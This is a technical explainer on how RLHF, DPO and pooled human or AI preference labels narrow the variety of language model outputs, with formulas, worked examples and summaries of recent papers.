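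$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}_x(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the second term does not depend on the tuned model. Maximising the objective therefore means bringing the tuned model as close as possible to $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ is narrow, a better optimiser or more computation only produces a narrow model more reliably.

The claim by GX-Chen and colleagues is conditional, since a stronger penalty or more equal rewards can make the target broad. It also depends on how collapse is defined. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that is possible under the reference model keeps a probability above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which all high-reward answers should have a high probability. Both results are correct, but a model will almost never produce an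 answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³, so the weaker guarantee doesn't help a user who wants a second joke.

Programs that check answers usually give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so all correct answers tie. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) prove that as β approaches zero, the target becomes the reference model with the wrong answers filtered out. They regard this as the right target because it preserves all the variety among the reference model's correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues call the same target narrow whenever the reference model strongly favours one correct answer. The second view seems more relevant to chat models, since the reference model has usually been through SFT and may already have strong favourites.

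### Forward and reverse divergence

A popular explanation is that the output concentrates because RLHF penalises the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, which averages over the answers of the tuned model $\pi$. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, averages instead over answers from $p$, the distribution that the model should match. Textbooks call the reverse direction "mode-seeking" and the forward direction "mass-covering". For example, when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two humps, minimising the reverse divergence tends to place the curve over one hump, while minimising the forward divergence tends to produce a wide curve that covers both humps and the valley between them. If this explanation is right, switching to the forward divergence should make the output less concentrated.

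GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't apply to language models. The two divergences lead to different results in the bell-curve example because a single bell curve cannot match two humps, and each divergence is minimised by a different imperfect fit. A language model is flexible enough to match both humps, and either divergence reaches zero only when it does.

The other reason is that the penalty in RLHF measures distance from the reference model, not from the target. Reversing its direction produces a different target, in which each answer has probability

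$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)}$$

The constant $\Lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula assumes that the reference model can produce at least one of the highest-reward answers. Two answers with equal rewards again keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. The table shows an example with unequal rewards, in which one of sixteen equally likely jokes has a higher reward than the other fifteen. It lists how often each ideal model tells that joke, which the reference model tells 6 percent of the time.

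| Reward gap divided by β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 25% |
| 2.8 | 52% | 68% |
| 6 | 96% | 85% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99% |

The forward penalty leaves more probability on the other jokes when the gap is large but concentrates the output more when the gap is small. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with a forward penalty does not, in general, amount to minimising a forward divergence to any fixed target, so "mass-covering" is a poor description of the training.

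Even training with a true forward divergence teaches a model to cover only the distribution the divergence is computed on. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a model with one mode for an old task and one for a new task. Forward-divergence training on data from the new task drives the weight of the old mode to zero, while the paper's reverse-divergence objective keeps both modes.

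Kruszewski and colleagues still attribute lost variety to the reverse divergence. They consider the filtered target diverse, but argue that minimising the reverse divergence to it makes a model concentrate on part of it. They used a range of divergences to that target, from near forward to near reverse, to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The versions near the reverse end did best with a single attempt at each theorem, while those near the forward end did best with 256. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also argues that the choice matters.

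The two positions are compatible because GX-Chen and colleagues describe models that reach their target exactly. Real models fall short of it, and the choice of divergence then affects which part of the target they miss. But choosing a divergence for approaching a target is different from merely reversing the penalty in RLHF.

### What happens during training

In an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, training narrowed the output more than the formula predicts. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce either 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both numbers equally. Under the ordinary objective, with various values of β, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one run, usually 1, which it already favoured. The ideal solution would have kept the original odds between the two numbers, however lopsided, so it cannot explain why some runs ended up giving only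 2.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path of training. They leave out the KL penalty and study expected return, the average reward of the model's own answers. In their simplified model, each answer $i$ has a probability $p_i$, controlled by its own adjustable score, and an advantage $a_i$, which is its reward minus the current average. If training climbs the gradient in tiny steps, then

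$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The probabilities appear on the right-hand side because the model learns from an answer only when it produces that answer. If two answers are equally good, the one the model already produces more often therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other.

In the earlier example, the common good joke has a probability of 30 percent, the rare good joke 2 percent, and the bad jokes, treated here as a single answer, 68 percent. If good jokes earn a reward of 1 and bad ones 0, the average reward is 0.32 and both good jokes have an advantage of 0.68. Weighted by probability, however, the common joke gets a push of 0.204 and the rare one only 0.014. Solving the equation numerically shows that the odds between them grow from 15 to 1 to about 200 to 1 by the time the bad jokes are down to 1 percent. By then the rare joke has fallen from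 2 percent to about 0.5 percent, even though it always earned the full reward. In the ideal RLHF solution, it would have risen to 6 percent.

Collapse is slower than exponential when rewards are equal, although Sinha and colleagues describe it as inevitable and exponential even in that case. As the bad answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages shrink towards zero, so the odds widen more and more slowly. In the example, each further tenfold drop in bad jokes only about triples the odds. Sinha and colleagues' equation also treats answers as separate items, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so rewarding one joke can make similar jokes more likely.

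Under both theories, the problem comes from the objective rather than a failure to explore, and small differences in reward can have large effects. The theories differ on equally good answers, because the ideal RLHF model keeps the reference model's odds between them, while training on expected return alone widens those odds. This difference comes from the penalty. When β is exactly zero, every mixture of equally good answers earns the same reward, so no single model is best and the result depends on the path of training. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model trained without the penalty collapses to the valid strategies that had the largest initial probability. Kruszewski and colleagues note that some developers set β to zero.

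A small positive β restores a unique best model but may act too late. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses training with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise. A model can get close to the maximum reward only if the penalty is weak, but a weak penalty starts to pull back strongly only after the probability of the best answers has fallen exponentially. A developer who stops training before this strong pull begins could get a narrower model than the one that maximises the objective.

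The formula also fails to predict what happened to Kirk and colleagues' summaries, which became less varied, not more, when they raised β.

Evidence from other training runs is mixed on whether collapse is inevitable. In a small grid world, Sinha and colleagues gave two destinations the same reward, with 35 paths leading to the first and 7 to the second. A model that used all the paths equally would reach the first destination five times as often as the second. They trained the model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of a group, and added a bonus for randomness. The model reached both destinations at first but later went to the first almost every time.

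They also trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, on puzzles with a known set of correct answers, this time with a KL penalty. After GRPO, the model produced 16 percent of the valid answers to causal puzzles, 32 percent for three-dimensional structures and 9.5 percent for logical expressions. Scaling each reward by the inverse of the answer's frequency raised these figures to between 44 and 90 percent, so training with unscaled rewards had left out many valid answers that the model could produce.

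Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report that Qwen and Phi models trained on reasoning problems improved at first, then abruptly lost accuracy. The models had also lost access to distinct ways of solving the problems. This happened under five training recipes, including two with a divergence penalty.

However, the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 kept most of the base model's variety even though they were trained without a KL penalty. Some of that variety may come from their more frequent wrong answers. Training can also end before the tendency to concentrate the output has had much effect.

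### How ranking losses can damage a model

DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, because Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from that solution. But the loss compares only two answers at a time, so it does little to constrain where the rest of the probability goes. Both answers in a pair can become less likely while the gap between them widens.

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) studied where that probability can end up. Before each token, a language model computes a vector called the hidden state, and its output layer converts this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Li and colleagues compared a model's hidden states before and after preference training. Part of the change was specific to each position in the text. The rest was a constant vector, which they call the common-mode offset. It appeared across positions and prompts, in both preferred and rejected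 answers.

The offset moves the preferred and rejected answers together, so a ranking loss barely penalises it. In four runs that later broke down, it lowered the log-probability of both by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 on average. It also raises the scores of the same tokens everywhere. Once one of these tokens scores higher than the token the original model would have chosen, it can take over the output.

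In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained to rank four responses to a driving situation by how severe the consequences would be. The trained model put the best response first in 99.5 percent of unseen cases, but when asked to write, it repeated the fragment "textt" in almost every sample. Adding the offset alone to an untrained copy caused the same kind of breakdown, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the broken model's token scores reduced its degenerate answers on 60 test prompts from 100 percent to none. Of 17 base models trained with this loss, 14 broke down.

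That loss differs from standard DPO in that it averages log-probabilities per token, and it keeps pushing until the preferred answer leads by about 42 per token. Standard DPO sums the log-probabilities over the whole answer, so its pressure fades at a lead of about 0.3 per token. SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model, is in between. The table shows the share of repetitive or nearly empty samples after Li and colleagues trained models on general preference data.

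| Training loss | Lead per token at which pressure fades | Usual amount of training | Three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 99% | 99% |
| SimPO from a base model, all parameters trained | 2.4 | 0.7% | 80% |
| SimPO from an SFT model | 3.0 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Standard DPO from a base model | 0.3 | 3% | 1% |

The offset also grew under standard DPO, but it stayed small and did not favour any particular token. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the breakdown, so Li and colleagues attribute DPO's stability to its training pressure fading early.

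Repeating "textt" is a different problem from always comparing time to a river. A milder offset could in principle give every answer a similar tone, since it acts in the same direction whatever the prompt, but Li and colleagues did not test for this. Supervised training without any ranking loss also produced an offset, so such an effect would not be unique to preference tuning.

Their results do show that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to what a model writes. Across 17 Llama-2 runs, the better a model ranked unseen answers, the less often an independent reward model preferred its writing to the base model's (rank correlation −0.78).

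## How pooled preferences turn a majority into near-unanimity

A small gap in reward can make the ideal RLHF model give nearly the same answer every time. Such gaps arise easily when raters want different things, because a reward model gives each answer a single score and has no record of which rater made which choice. Fitting the scores determines which answer ranks highest, and maximising them then removes most of the other answers.

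### One score for people who disagree

Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A > B > C, and the other 40 percent rank them B > C > A. A might be blunt, B tactful, and C tactful but far too long. A developer shows raters random pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model to all their choices together. At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each score is zero, so for every answer $a$

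$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the answer's win rates against the others. This sum is called the answer's Borda count, after a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The left-hand side is the sum of the win rates predicted by the fitted scores. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs.

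| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, although A is the first choice of 60 percent of raters. Solving the equations gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 58 percent of raters would pick B over A, when 60 percent actually pick A. The reward can therefore favour a compromise over the majority's favourite, which may be reasonable here, since nobody ranks B last and 40 percent rank A last.

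The winner also depends on which other answers raters see. If C never appeared, A would win by 60 to 40. The answers usually come from the SFT model, so the kinds of answers it tends to produce affect which group's preference wins. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the majority in this example pretended to like B least, B's count would fall to 0.8 and A would win.

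Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The information briefly distracts the majority and may determine whether a poorer student can afford to go, yet the pooled reward ranks it below other content. If differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Otherwise it may not, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

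The same problem arises when a developer pools different instructions. For its preference dataset HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked annotators for the more helpful answer in one half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chat model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpful half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 percent of these prompts. The figure was 4 percent for a model trained on the harmless half and 25 percent for one trained on both.

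### From a split to near-certainty

With only two answers, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the raters exactly. If a share $p$ of them prefer $y_1$, the reward gap is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Putting this gap into the ideal RLHF solution gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

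Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the result as $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. The result also holds for DPO. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the shares are raised to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the ideal model gives the majority's answer if the reference model gives both answers equally often.

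| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split in preferences becomes a split of about a million to one in the model's answers. For the majority's preference to account for 99 percent of answers, a majority of 61 percent is enough at β = 0.1, and just above 51 percent is enough at β = 0.01.

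In the example with three answers and β = 0.1, the ideal model gives B about 95 percent of the time and A about 5 percent. If the comparisons had not included C, it would give A 98 percent of the time. The model gives one answer almost every time in both cases, but including C changes that answer from A to B.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects that pooling serves a hypothetical average user and so fully satisfies no one. That describes B fairly well but not the two-answer case, where the majority gets almost exactly what it wants. In one of Gârbacea's examples, 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats. At β = 0.1, the ideal model would give direct answers 98 percent of the time rather than average the two styles.

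For more than two answers, Slocum and colleagues replace $p$ with the share of people who like an answer best. In their imagined survey on how best to reduce income inequality, 55 percent choose a higher minimum wage, 20 percent education and training, 15 percent a universal basic income and 10 percent lower taxes on the wealthy. At β = 0.1 and with equal reference probabilities, the ideal model would recommend a higher minimum wage more than 99.99 percent of the time. This version of the formula works only if a single set of scores can reproduce everyone's choices. The example with A, B and C doesn't meet that condition, and the formula would wrongly favor A.

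The same arithmetic applies to style. Slocum and colleagues argue that when a rater has no strong preference between two synonyms, the ideal model will still use one of them nearly all the time. This would not happen with an exact tie, because equal rewards leave the reference model's odds unchanged, but exact ties are rare in real data. If a hundred raters choose between two synonyms at random, the result is 55 to 45 or more lopsided over a third of the time, and β = 0.1 turns 55 to 45 into 88 to 12. Chance alone can therefore make a chat model use one word far more often than its synonym, unless the reward model averages out such accidents over many similar pairs.

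### A reference model that already leans

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* for an extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. They attribute it to the reference model. Even with a perfect reward and β = 1, where the exponent has no effect, the ideal model reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model gives the two answers equally often.

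Suppose the reference model gives $y_1$ 99 times as often as $y_2$, but 80 percent of raters prefer $y_2$. At β = 1, the ideal model still gives $y_1$ 96 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives $y_2$ more than 10,000 times as often as $y_1$. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, therefore overcomes the reference model's bias, but the model then almost always gives the response the majority prefers. A value of β in between would reproduce the 80/20 split for this pair but get other pairs wrong. To fix this, both papers propose a different penalty, which Xiao and colleagues call preference matching and Slocum and colleagues call soft preference learning.

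To test whether reference models are so lopsided, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and with the smaller OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is responsible, because every extra token lowers the probability of a text. If so, the measurement is also limited as evidence about opinions. A model can word the same view in thousands of ways, so a long answer can be very improbable as an exact text even if the view it expresses is common.

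### Small groups and the pooled reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. They divide raters into groups, where group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the preference data. Fitting one reward to everyone amounts to fitting the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by these shares. If $\phi^*$ stands for the parameters of the pooled reward and $\phi_u^*$ for those of the group's own reward, then

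$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $D$ is a limit on the size of the text features used to compute the reward, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preference probabilities, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they always choose opposite answers. A theorem converts the mismatch into a minimum loss for the group, compared with a model trained only for it. This minimum is larger for small or distinctive groups and for small β.

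"Impossibility" is a strong word for this theorem. One reward can't equal two different rewards, and the theorem adds a minimum size for the mismatch. It doesn't show that one model can't please both groups. In the paper's first experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for simulated raters, of whom 80 percent wanted a positive review and 20 percent a short one. A review can easily be both, but RLHF with the pooled reward produced positive reviews that were too long. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model to raise the reward of the worse-off group, it wrote reviews that were positive and short.

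In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different tastes. The table shows how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices as the first group's share of the data grew.

| Size of first group to second | Correct for first group | Correct for second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

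Once the first group is twice the size of the second, the reward model predicts the second group's choices about as well as a coin toss. At 10 to 1, it does clearly worse. Real minorities may not fare as badly, because GPT-4 was following written instructions about what each group likes, and people's tastes overlap less neatly.

### What real raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual choices behind two datasets that developers had previously released only in pooled form. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These figures exclude pairs where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference.

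The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and labelled the likely reasons for disagreement, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, at 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Format was a factor in 20 and 32 percent respectively, an unclear request in about a fifth of each, and factual errors or broken output in only 14 and 24 percent. So most of the disagreement concerned style, although some raters also differed over whether and how a model should refuse a request. The labels are guesses, since nobody asked the raters for their reasons, and researchers can usually think of a sensible reason even for a choice that a tired rater made at random.

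Zhang and colleagues found that reward models produced similar score gaps on pairs where raters disagreed and pairs where they agreed. On MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie, a reward model trained on majority votes still gave the higher-scoring response an average win probability of 66 percent. At β = 0.1, this becomes odds of about 760 to one. Training on every rater's choice lowered the probability to 58 percent, which still becomes odds of 25 to one.

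Developers often take a majority vote among raters before training, and this vote already exaggerates the split. If raters prefer an answer by 60 to 40, a panel of three will pick it 65 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, that raises the ideal model's odds of choosing that answer over the other from about 58 to one to about 450 to one.

Three to five raters are too few to show how opinions are divided, so Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests. Raters often disagreed widely, and on some pairs their judgments were spread almost evenly across all the options. Scores from six leading reward models correlated less well with the average human rating on the contested pairs and on pairs of similar quality. Part of that drop is expected, because any two measures correlate less well once the clear differences are gone. But these are also the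 cases where a small error in the reward can lead a model to stop giving a good answer.

A forced choice can also hide that a rater likes both answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each answer to prompts about contested local matters as acceptable or not. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two answers were each approved by two or more of the three judges. The paper's example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia, can be acceptable answers.

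The percentage shows that people often find more than one answer good enough. A record of only the preferred answer would miss this. Chua and colleagues see the percentage as evidence of several valid cultural viewpoints that a single winner would hide, but it doesn't support that on its own. The participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for distinct viewpoints.

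### When the disagreement is noise

The obvious defence of amplification is that much disagreement is just error. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their own remedy, which loses quality when it brings the model too close to the raters' proportions. They cite a 37 percent disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF and add that researchers attribute much of it to random noise. (Xiao and colleagues also cite 37 percent, but appear to attribute it to the labellers of OpenAI's InstructGPT.)

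Suppose raters compare two answers to a sum, and each rater has a 75 percent chance of spotting the correct one. Two raters will then disagree about 37 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, the ideal model favors the correct answer by about 59,000 to one, which is what users want. Now suppose that every rater is consistent, and a quarter of them prefer the shorter of two replies. The disagreement rate, the reward and the resulting model are the same, but the model almost never gives the reply that a quarter of people prefer.

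Pooling has a statistical advantage when answers have true scores. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a model that gives each answer a single score with one that estimates every pair separately. If true scores exist, the first model uses all the comparisons involving an answer to estimate its score, and with $K$ answers the bound on its error is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{K}$.

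Having the same person judge the same pair twice helps tell the two situations apart. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They changed their answer 32 percent of the time, or 26 percent when their first preference had been strong and 41 percent when it had been slight. If the HH-RLHF raters were equally inconsistent, that alone would explain most of their 37 percent. The comparison is loose because these participants were judging answers to their own past questions, some of which used personal details, and switching to "about the same" counted as a change.

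Amplification cleans up such noise only if raters are right more often than wrong and their mistakes are independent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that these conditions often fail on questions of value. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people give answers when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In two datasets of human ratings, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. For 18.6 percent of prompts, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. The new verdicts aren't necessarily right, but the reversals show that a majority can depend on the least reliable raters, and a small β would still turn that majority into near-certainty.

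Raters can also be consistent without sharing a standard. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, one rater may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would pass a repeat test. Small panels make it harder to tell why raters disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, concedes that with three raters per post, a two-to-one split could mean a real difference in values or one person misreading the post.

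Amplifying the majority preference is therefore easiest to justify for mathematics, code and factual questions, where raters are trying to identify the same correct answer, and hardest to justify for length, tone and contested opinions. Standard RLHF uses one β for all of them, so a setting that suppresses arithmetic errors will also suppress minority preferences.

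## How raters' taste for familiar text enters the reward

A taste that raters share can narrow a model's output, just as pooling their ratings does when they disagree. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues argue that people like familiar, predictable text, so a rater choosing between two equally good answers tends to pick the more conventional one, a tendency they call typicality bias. Unlike random rating errors, a shared bias doesn't average out when a developer hires more raters.

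The hypothesis draws on several psychological findings that predate chat models. People come to like things they have met often (the mere-exposure effect), and things that come to mind easily seem more likely to them (the availability heuristic). Text that is easy to process seems truer and better written to them (ease of processing is called processing fluency). According to schema congruity theory, people also examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe. These findings make the bias plausible but can't show how strong it is when someone rates a chatbot's answers.

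### From a mild taste to a sharper model

Zhang and colleagues use the probability of a text under the base model as a measure of how typical it is, because the base model learned to predict an enormous body of text. They then split the reward into true quality and a bonus for typicality with weight $\alpha$:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

They also include a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels. If tuning starts from the base model, putting this reward into the ideal RLHF solution gives

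$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}{\beta}\Big) \;=\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Among equally good answers the last factor is the same, so the ideal model raises the base model's probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the base model chooses between two equally good jokes 60 to 40. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the power is 3 and the split becomes 77 to 23. At a power of 10, it becomes about 98 to 2. This is like lowering the temperature, but on whole answers instead of single tokens.

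When answers are equally good, the one that the base model already writes more often always gets a higher reward because of the bias. Without the bias, the answers would keep their original odds. The bias can't create a favourite, because two jokes that start out equally likely stay that way whatever power their probabilities are raised to. It could, however, turn a slight lead into a large one, as happened with the number 7 in West and Potts's experiment. It could also push rival companies' models in the same direction, since their base models learn from similar web text.

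When tuning starts from the SFT model, as it usually does, the ideal model multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. The two factors combine into a single power of the base model's probabilities only if SFT left those probabilities unchanged.

### The test on human ratings

To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. For each answer they computed the average log-probability per token under two large base models, and tested whether this average predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted weight on log-probability was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07.

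With the Llama model, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would win about 59 percent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the weights were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

The formula needs a weight on the log-probability of the whole answer, but the fitted 0.57 is a weight on the average per token, so it has to be divided by the number of tokens. Without that division, the power would be 6.7 at β = 0.1. For two jokes of twenty tokens each, the weight becomes 0.0285. The power is then about 1.3 at β = 0.1 and 3.9 at β = 0.01, which would turn the 60/40 split into 63/37 or 83/17. For answers of 200 tokens, the powers are only 1.03 and 1.3. Taken literally, the fit therefore predicts clear sharpening for short answers under a weak penalty and very little for long ones.

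The fitted weight is in units of the log-odds that one answer is rated more helpful than another. A reward model may use a different scale, which would change the power.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simpler check on 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets, counting how often a base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Across five base models, the rate ranged from 51.6 to 61.7 percent. They describe all the results as above chance, but the margin of error with 2,500 pairs is about two points, so the lowest result could be due to chance. That result is from a dataset of human-rated summaries, on which every model scored lower than on the other datasets. GPT-4 provided the ratings for one of those others, UltraFeedback, so agreement there isn't evidence about human preferences.

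This check also doesn't control for quality, and better answers may be more probable. *When are likely answers right?* reports that a model's more probable answers are often more correct, although this depends on the task, the model and the sampling method.

### Familiar, or simply better?

Matching on correctness removes only part of this problem. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness or relevance, and a clear, relevant answer is probably easier for a base model to predict than a muddled one. Some of the 0.57 may therefore be a reward for good writing. Length could also contribute, because the HelpSteer fit doesn't adjust for it. The opening words of a text are often the hardest to predict, so longer answers tend to be more predictable per token, and raters may like them for being thorough.

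In a study of scientific writing, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer texts that a language model had improved, especially for clarity and excitement. This suggests people can like machine-polished prose for good reasons. But the raters preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases, and they disagreed about which version seemed more trustworthy or authentic.

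A better test would keep the content the same and change only the wording. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, came close to this. They had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts, and listed the words the tuned version used more. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4 to 125. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts, each abstract about 105 words long. Both abstracts in a pair came from the same keywords, but one contained many of the listed words and the other few. They chose raters from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia to resemble the workforce AI companies often hire.

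Raters chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time. If a reward model learned that preference exactly, and the two abstracts were equally likely before RLHF, the ideal RLHF model would choose the one with more of these words 72 percent of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.01. A preference too weak for any single rater to notice could therefore produce an obvious habit in the model's writing.

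The preference itself is uncertain, though. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to twenty. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. Its standard error works out to about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split is within the margin of error.

If the preference is real, typicality bias does not easily explain it, because the favoured words, such as "underscore", are rare in the base model's output. Juzek and Ward suggest that people skimming unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. This habit would also make models sound alike, but the base model's probabilities would not predict which words raters favour.

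Familiarity can also put readers off. When the word-rich abstract in a pair contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6 percent of the time, against 54.5 percent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward, who noticed this only after the fact, compare it to the backlash against "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), which reports an earlier experiment with 201 participants in India, examined that word separately because so many of the experiment's abstracts opened with it. Some readers seem to tire of such words once they associate them with chatbots, though the mere-exposure effect would predict that readers come to like familiar words.

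### AI judges and reward models

AI models now supply many of the preference labels that developers train on, so their preferences also enter the reward. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared AI judges with human voters on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous chatbots. They measured each answer's perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. Four of the six judges with available probabilities favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the human voters did. Whether a judge had written the answer itself made little difference for most judges. Wataoka and colleagues plotted the human votes against perplexity but did not quantify the relationship, so their study is at best a partial check on Zhang and colleagues' claim about people.

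Later work finds the same tendency but attributes less to it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between an AI judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. The judge still favoured English answers over Chinese ones when perplexity differences were equal.

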